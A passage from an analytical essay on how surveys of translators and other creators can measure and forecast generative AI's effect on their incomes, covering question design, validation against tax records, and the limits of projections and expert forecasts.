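1. How much did you earn from translation this year and last year, how many hours did you work, and what were your usual rates?
2. How many of those hours did you spend correcting machine translations?
3. If your income changed, what was the main reason?
4. Did any of the following raise or lower your income: gaining or losing a client, clients' budgets, cheaper competitors, your health, your own choice of hours, older translation software, generative AI, or the new national licence fee for translators?
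5. If generative AI played a part, what did the client buy before, what does it buy now, and how do you know that AI was involved?

Like the Belgian survey, this one asks about income before causes, but translators whose income rose would also answer the questions about causes. The third question is open and comes before the fourth, which is prompted, so comparing the answers would also show how much prompting raises the number who mention AI.

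The licence fee does not exist, so if 3% of respondents say it affected them, careless answers probably add about as much to the figure for AI. Including the fee would not detect people who answer carefully but are wrong about the cause. The list could therefore also include something closer to AI that could hardly affect the respondent, such as image generators for a translator of legal contracts. If many translators chose it, they would probably be blaming AI in general rather than describing what had happened to them.

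The survey could also test the effect of showing a random half of respondents a news story about AI layoffs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) ran a similar experiment in the first round of their Danish survey, reported in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*. They told randomly chosen workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. The workers' estimates moved about 15% of the way toward the experts', and the change lasted at least two weeks.

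Researchers should ask permission to link each person's answers to her tax records. They could then check whether people who reported a 20% fall in income really had one. Those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the tax authority should also publish the average change in income for all 5,000 people invited to take the survey. If incomes fell by 15% among those who replied but by 5% among everyone invited, the replies would overstate the average loss.

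Tax records would confirm the size of a fall in income but not its cause. To test the cause, researchers could compare translators whose languages AI handles well with translators whose languages it handles badly, provided the two groups' incomes had moved together before ChatGPT. If the first group lost more income and blamed AI more often, their claims about AI would be much more credible. If both groups lost the same amount and only the first blamed AI, many people in that group would probably be wrong about the cause.

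## How far reported losses can support a forecast

Even a perfect survey of translators' losses would describe only what had already happened to translators. To use it to forecast AI's effect on jobs, a researcher has to convert the share who report a loss into an average effect, then estimate how that effect will change in later years and how it will differ in other occupations.

### From a share to an average

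The conversion itself is simple:

average change = (share gaining × mean gain) − (share losing × mean loss).

In the Society of Authors' survey, 43% of translators said AI had reduced the value of their income, and Hui and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT reduced the earnings of writers on Upwork by 5.2%. If both figures described the same group and nobody in it gained, the mean loss among the 43% would be 5.2% ÷ 0.43, or about 12%. If another 10% of the group had gained 20% each, the mean loss among the 43% would have to be about 17% to produce the same overall average.

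The two figures come from different populations, so this doesn't show that British translators lost 12%. It shows only that the figures are compatible.

The formula also assumes that everyone started with a similar income. Suppose that 43 of every 100 translators lost income, and that those 43 had earned £10,000 each, perhaps because they translate part-time, while the other 57 had earned £30,000 each. If the 43 each lost 12%, the group's total income would fall by 2.4%, less than half the 5.2% that the formula gives.

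People can also misjudge how much of a loss AI caused, so a forecaster has to multiply by AI's share of the loss as well. The table starts from the same 43% each time and assumes nobody gained.

| Mean loss among the 43% | Share of that loss due to AI | Average effect of AI on income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.3% |
| 10% | 100% | −4.3% |
| 40% | 30% | −5.2% |
| 40% | 100% | −17.2% |

The largest effect is about thirteen times the smallest. An average fall of 5.2% could also mean that the translators who reported a loss lost 12%, entirely because of AI, or that they lost 40%, mostly for other reasons. Even a researcher who knew the average effect exactly could not work out from it what had happened to them.

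Better questions would narrow the range considerably. If a survey established that the mean loss was between 15% and 20%, and that AI caused between half and four-fifths of it, the average effect would be between 3.2% and 6.9%. That would be a useful estimate of past harm, but not yet a forecast.

### What a projection adds

A forecast for the whole workforce depends on how far other occupations resemble translation. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that 61% of service firms in the New York region used AI in 2026, but that at the median firm using it, only 17% of workers did. This could mean that most of the effect is still to come. It could also mean that AI is less useful in many jobs than in translation, since about half of the firms that did not use AI said it didn't suit their type of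 work.

AI models will also improve, and even specialists find it hard to predict how fast. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, asked its panel to forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. METR measures length by the time a human expert would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

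Falling prices could add to translators' losses too. A publisher that finds AI translation too expensive to check and correct today may switch to it when the cost halves. Cheaper AI may also push down the rates of translators who keep their work.

New demand, by contrast, increases the need for human work. Suppose the translation agency's 3,000 hours of human work cover 1,000 documents at three hours each, and software cuts the human time to an hour and a half per document. If customers still order 1,000 documents, the agency needs only 1,500 hours. If lower prices lead them to order 2,000, it needs 3,000 hours again, and if they order 2,500, it needs 3,750. A survey of translators can't show which of these will happen, because that depends on how many documents customers order.

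Finally, some workers change occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users had become more likely than non-users to do so since ChatGPT's release. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They were too few to raise average earnings, and some might have done well without chatbots. Still, a translator who loses half her translation income and retrains may lose less than half her total income, so a forecast about translators' work is different from a forecast about their living standards.

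Each of these estimates widens the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks better models might leave the present effect unchanged or double it, and that lower prices might do the same. A range of 1.3% to 17% then becomes 1.3% to 69%, before she considers new demand or any other occupation.

### Why the early trend is a poor guide

Extending the trend from 2023 or 2024 would avoid relying on these estimates, but it would assume that all the causes of the trend stay the same. The share of British photographers who reported losing work to AI rose from 30% to 58% in the five months to February 2025. At that pace, every member of their association would have lost work by the autumn of 2025. Yet Digital Camera World gives the share as 58% again in January 2026, although this may be the older figure repeated.

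Part of the problem is that the question covers only whether people have ever lost work, so it can't distinguish harm that has stopped from harm that is accumulating among the same people. Suppose 30 of 100 translators lose a commission in one year, and the same 30 lose another the next year. The survey would find 30% both times, although the total number of lost commissions had doubled. It would also find 30% if nobody lost a commission in the second year.

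Early trends in records are also a poor basis for straight-line forecasts. If the earnings of writers on Upwork had kept falling by 5.2% every five months after ChatGPT's release, they would have been about 35% lower by March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang found that contracts in the most exposed fields were 9.6% lower, relative to unexposed fields, in the year to that month. Contracts and earnings are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the early pace did not continue. Hui and colleagues had warned against such a projection, stating that "the long-term implications may be significantly different" (quoted in TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*).

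A trend can also reverse. Web developers on one platform gained work in 2023, but web development's share of Upwork postings fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. If the falling share reflected less work, a forecast that extended the early gains would have got the direction wrong.

The New York Fed's surveys of employers are just as hard to extrapolate from. Among service firms using AI, 10% reported AI layoffs in 2024, 1% in 2025 and 4% in 2026. As shares of all service firms, these figures are about 2.5%, 0.4% and 2.4%. The 2026 share is close to the 2024 share because many more firms now use AI. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first two surveys would have expected no AI layoffs in 2026. With percentages this small, a handful of firms may account for much of the change.

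### Employers' expectations and what followed

A forecaster could use people's expectations instead of extending past losses. The European Writers' Council reports that 78% of illustrators expected AI to harm their future income, about twice the 37% who said it already had. The 78% would be a reasonable forecast of the share who will eventually report harm if similar expectations had come true before. The Society of Authors could find out whether these expectations came true by asking the same illustrators what has happened to their income since.

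The New York Fed has done a rough check of this kind on employers. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), 13% of service firms expected in August 2025 to lay people off because of AI within six months. About the same share had expected layoffs a year earlier, but only 1% then reported any. The table compares the firms' expectations in 2025 with what they reported in 2026.

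| Change because of AI | Service firms expecting it, August 2025 | Service firms reporting it, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laying workers off | 13% | 4% |
| Hiring fewer workers | Nearly a quarter | About 15% |
| Hiring more workers | 10–15% | About 13% |
| Retraining workers | Nearly half | Just over a third |

Firms expected three times as many layoffs as they later reported. They may have expected AI to change their business faster than it did. Pessimism alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because they also overestimated how much they would retrain their staff.

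The comparison is imperfect because the periods don't match. Expectations from August 2025 covered the months to February 2026, while the reports in August 2026 covered the six months after that, so a layoff in November 2025 would appear in neither year's reports. The mix of firms using AI had also changed, since many had only just adopted it. Still, managers who decide on layoffs themselves were wrong by a factor of three over a few months, which is a good reason for caution about freelancers' expectations of their clients.

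### Whether workers can predict their own job losses

Economists have tested workers' predictions for much longer. The Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that mainly follows people over 50, asks workers for the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. Later interviews show whether they did. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that the answers helped predict job loss even after he accounted for demographic characteristics usually associated with it.

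Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, examined 26,640 answers from the same survey. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job at 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost it. This fivefold overestimate may reflect mistakes as well as pessimism, because mistakes push the average up when the true risk is close to zero, just as they inflate reports of rare losses.

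The answers were much better at showing which workers were at higher risk. Among workers with similar jobs and backgrounds, each extra percentage point in the answer was associated with an increase of about 0.08 percentage points in the actual probability of losing a job. A worker who answered 50% was therefore about 4 percentage points more likely to lose her job than a similar worker who answered zero.

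Families acted on these beliefs too. The spouse of a worker who put the chance above 50% was about 2 percentage points more likely to have started working than the spouse of a worker who answered zero. This suggests that people meant what they said, even if their numbers were too high.

However, workers did not see far ahead. Hendren estimates that workers get about 80% of their information about a coming job loss in the last year before it, and another 10% in the year before that. A survey in 2026 might therefore help forecast job losses in 2027, but would help very little with 2030.

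Dutch evidence shows that the accuracy of workers' forecasts depends on what "losing a job" means. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019), in *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, linked nearly 20,000 answers to official employment records. Workers put their chance of losing their job at 17.7% on average, and 21.9% of their contracts ended within a year. But about half of these workers went straight to a new contract, and only 3.8% of the whole sample moved onto unemployment benefits. Workers slightly underestimated the risk if they meant the end of a contract. If they meant unemployment, they overestimated it nearly fivefold, although their answers predicted this outcome best.

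People know less about how their own risk compares with risk elsewhere. Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025), in *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk*, found that unemployed Austrians preferred firms with few past layoffs but significantly misjudged which firms those were. A translator with a good idea of her own prospects may likewise have a poor idea of an accountant's.

### Do these results carry over to AI?

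The results of Hendren and of Pettinicchi and Vellekoop apply best to an employee who can see AI taking over her tasks and is asked about the next year. If her manager has started sending routine documents to software, she may know about a threat to her job before it appears in any record. Neither study covered the self-employed, so we can't infer from their results whether freelancers can predict lost commissions.

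Workers may also find it harder to judge the risk from a new technology than the ordinary risks of a job. Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025) compared Americans' expectations with estimates of their actual risk and found that expectations were slow to adjust when the risk changed. Workers could therefore overestimate their risk in normal times and still underestimate it if AI began to displace people quickly, so it would not be safe to divide every stated risk by five to match Hendren's result.

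News coverage could have the opposite effect and raise workers' estimates even when nothing has changed at their own workplaces. Researchers would need to follow people through several years of AI adoption to learn which error is larger.

Answers to creators' surveys are also harder to check. "Will AI harm your future income?" has no deadline and no minimum loss, so an illustrator who answers yes can never be proved wrong. A trade association could instead ask illustrators for the percent chance that their income from illustration will be at least 20% lower next year. If those who gave a 60% chance later had such a fall more often than those who gave a 20% chance, that would be evidence that the question has some value for forecasting. Asking separately about AI would still be useful, but checking the total fall doesn't require identifying its cause.

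### Published projections for 2028

Organisations representing creators have published projections that look much more precise than these surveys. Two societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers, GEMA in Germany and SACEM in France, commissioned one of the first. CISAC's *Sacem and GEMA unveil results of study* puts 27% of creators' revenue at risk, with a cumulative loss of €2.7 billion for the two societies' members by 2028.

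Goldmedia's *AI and Music* describes a survey of the societies' members as a key part of the study. It took place in October and November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Goldmedia also analysed existing research and, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Generative AI music market to be worth $3bn by 2028*, interviewed experts. The same article puts the number of people surveyed at 15,073. That is a large sample for a survey of composers and music publishers, but its size only makes the survey a more precise measure of what respondents experienced and believed in 2023. It doesn't make their beliefs about 2028 more accurate.

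CISAC, an international confederation of collecting societies, later commissioned a worldwide study of music and audiovisual work from the consultancy PMP Strategy. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) reports as the main result that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue is at risk by 2028. For music, this would mean a loss of €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years.

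PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) draws on market data, existing studies, workshops and about 50 interviews with people in the industry, including creators, producers and technology companies. The consultants estimated how much of the market AI-generated works would take and how much of that would come out of creators' income. They developed and checked their assumptions with CISAC and collecting societies, which know the market well but also campaign for creators to be paid when AI companies use their work. PMP Strategy warns that some assumptions may prove wrong and does not guarantee the conclusions.

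The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. If losses grew by the same percentage each year from 2024 to 2028, and totalled €10 billion with €4 billion in the last year, they would have started at about €0.7 billion and grown by 55% a year. With the same start and 30% growth, the loss in 2028 would be about €2 billion. Nobody could have measured the right rate in 2024, and a survey of creators' losses up to that year would have helped only with estimating the starting point.

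The 24% is also a loss compared with a world without generative AI, not compared with today. Suppose music creators' revenue would have grown from €100 to €130 by 2028 without generative AI. A 24% loss would leave them with about €99, almost what they had at the start. The figure therefore doesn't mean that creators will earn 24% less than they do now, although they would still be much worse off than without generative AI.

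The similarity of the 27% and 24% projections adds little confidence, because collecting societies commissioned both studies and both depend on judgments about how quickly AI-generated works will replace human ones. Both are projections of revenue, so they don't estimate how many composers or scriptwriters will lose their work. The best test would be to estimate the royalties the societies would have paid in 2025 and 2026 without AI, subtract what they actually paid, and compare the difference with the projected losses.

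### What expert forecasters use instead

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy usually start from what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and expected it in 2050 if that happened. The median year was 2047 among superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

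This is a forecast of capability, and employers might react to such AI in many ways. The panel's definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human work, and at that price a translation agency might well keep its translators. But displacement could also begin decades before AI met the definition, since an agency can replace a translator with software that can't do accounting.

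Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about employment more directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public, and described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all the work of paralegals and customer service agents.

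Even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Without that assumption, the median respondent in each group expected only a small decline, consistent with an ageing population.

Economists explained their forecasts with historical growth rates, the slow spread of earlier technologies, demographic change, likely government policies and possible shortages of infrastructure. None of these comes from asking workers whether AI has cost them income. They are also an imperfect guide, because no earlier technology could do most cognitive work.

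Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how it would respond to very capable AI, rather than of how fast AI would improve. Two economists who agree about how capable AI will be in 2030 can therefore still expect very different levels of employment in 2050.

AI could produce usable translations years before it could do most other office work, so translators have already experienced part of what other occupations may face. Harm surveys could show whether they kept their hours at lower rates, found new kinds of work or left the profession, which is evidence about how a labour market responds. The evidence would be limited, because translators are often freelancers and a client can replace them one document at a time. But it would bear on the question that divides the experts, unlike another measurement of AI's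 abilities.

### Surveys as an early warning

Harm surveys are most useful for forecasting when researchers repeat the same questions and track where the answers change. There is good evidence that simple survey questions can give advance notice of job losses in general. *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting Unemployment* examined 29 European countries and found that people's fear of unemployment predicted changes in the unemployment rate 12 months later, even after accounting for recent unemployment and lasting differences between countries. Businesses' expectations about employment also helped predict these changes.

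Individuals' fears can be much too high and still be useful in this way. If people always overstate their risk by about the same amount, a rise in the average answer still indicates a rise in risk. The same applies to mistaken reports of past losses. In the earlier example, only 0.5% of workers had lost a job to AI, but mistaken answers raised the survey's figure to about 3%. If the true share rose to 1.5% the next year and people made mistakes at the same rate, the survey would find about 4%, so the increase of one percentage point would be almost exactly right even though both figures were far too high.

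Detecting such a small increase takes a large sample. With 1,250 respondents a year, as in Dixon's survey, the margin of error on the change would be about 1.4 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 2,700 respondents a year. Surveys of trades such as translation, where reported losses are much more common, could detect important changes more easily, as long as similar kinds of people replied each year.

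The rate of mistakes also has to stay roughly constant. A year of headlines about AI layoffs could raise the number of people who blame AI even if nothing else changed. Repeating a question that does not mention AI would help reveal this. James and Pendell report that the share of American employees who said their employer was cutting its workforce nearly tripled between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, then held steady at about 21% in early 2026. If reports of AI losses rose while this share and workers' incomes stayed level, changing beliefs would be a likely explanation.

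Answers to the general question can't show on their own that AI caused the cuts. In Gallup's survey, federal employees were the most likely to report cuts, at nearly 38%, and government policy is a more obvious explanation than AI. A useful early-warning survey would therefore include both kinds of question and cover several occupations at once.

Researchers could ask translators, illustrators, bookkeepers, paralegals and customer service workers every year what work they had lost in the past 12 months. If bookkeepers began to describe the same changes that translators described in 2024, losing first a few routine tasks and then whole accounts, that would suggest displacement was spreading. Payroll records might not show it until employers stopped replacing people who left.

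Forecasters would still need to know how often such a warning comes true. They could compare each year's answers with the next year's tax records for the same occupations. If occupations with rising reports of lost work regularly went on to lose more income than others, forecasters could use the next rise in a forecast. If they did not, the reports might still describe individual losses accurately, but they would not predict later losses well.
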